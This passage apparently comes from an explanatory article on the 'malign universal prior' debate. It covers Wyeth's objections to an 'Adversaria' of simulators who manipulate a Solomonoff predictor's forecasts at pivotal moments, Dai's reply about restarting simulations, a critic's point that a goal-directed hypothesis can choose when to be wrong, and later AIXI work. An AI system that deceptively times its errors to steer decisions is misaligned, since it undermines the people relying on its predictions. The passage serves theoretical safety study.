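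Adversaria must also be simple, have a great deal of computing power, and produce intelligent life fairly early, since, as Demski had noticed, very late times may take too many bits to specify. Its inhabitants have to care about influencing other mathematical universes, which Wyeth suspects is a philosophical mistake. If there are several such universes, their inhabitants may need to coordinate, although none of them can compute the universal prior to predict what the others will do.

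The threat should also fade with time. Wyeth expects interference only after pivotal moments, which have short descriptions. There are only about two million descriptions of 20 bits or less, so such moments become rarer as history goes on, and each one that passes without interference is evidence against Adversaria. Dai's answer was that the simulators can shut down a simulation after interfering and start another from an untouched copy, which keeps their share of the weight from shrinking. Wyeth still thinks Predictoria would eventually learn the truth, but accepts that this could take many years and that fear of interference might distort important decisions in the meantime.

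In the comments, one participant remained unconvinced and expected the argument to fail at one of these obstacles if anyone tried to formalize it. This participant trusted the bound on total error. A critic offered perhaps $400 for a post explaining how such a bound could rule out a hypothesis with goals of its own. The critic argued that such a hypothesis predicts very well on average and can choose when to be wrong, so its total error stays far below the bound.

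Wyeth concluded that the argument isn't obviously flawed, but that the universal prior probably isn't malign "in practice". No robot could run Solomonoff induction, and Wyeth didn't know whether the argument applied to the approximations a robot could run.

*Malign Prior Arguments*, which Demski last edited in February 2026, lists no later post on the subject. Some recent theoretical work concerns the foundations instead. Sterkenburg (2026) argues that Solomonoff's theory fails to meet two computability requirements for a universal predictor. Other theorists have extended AIXI to agents that predict their own actions as well as their observations and so must treat themselves as part of the universe. Such an agent would not make the mistake that changed Wyeth's mind, but it might be exposed to the simulation warfare that Taylor described in 2017.
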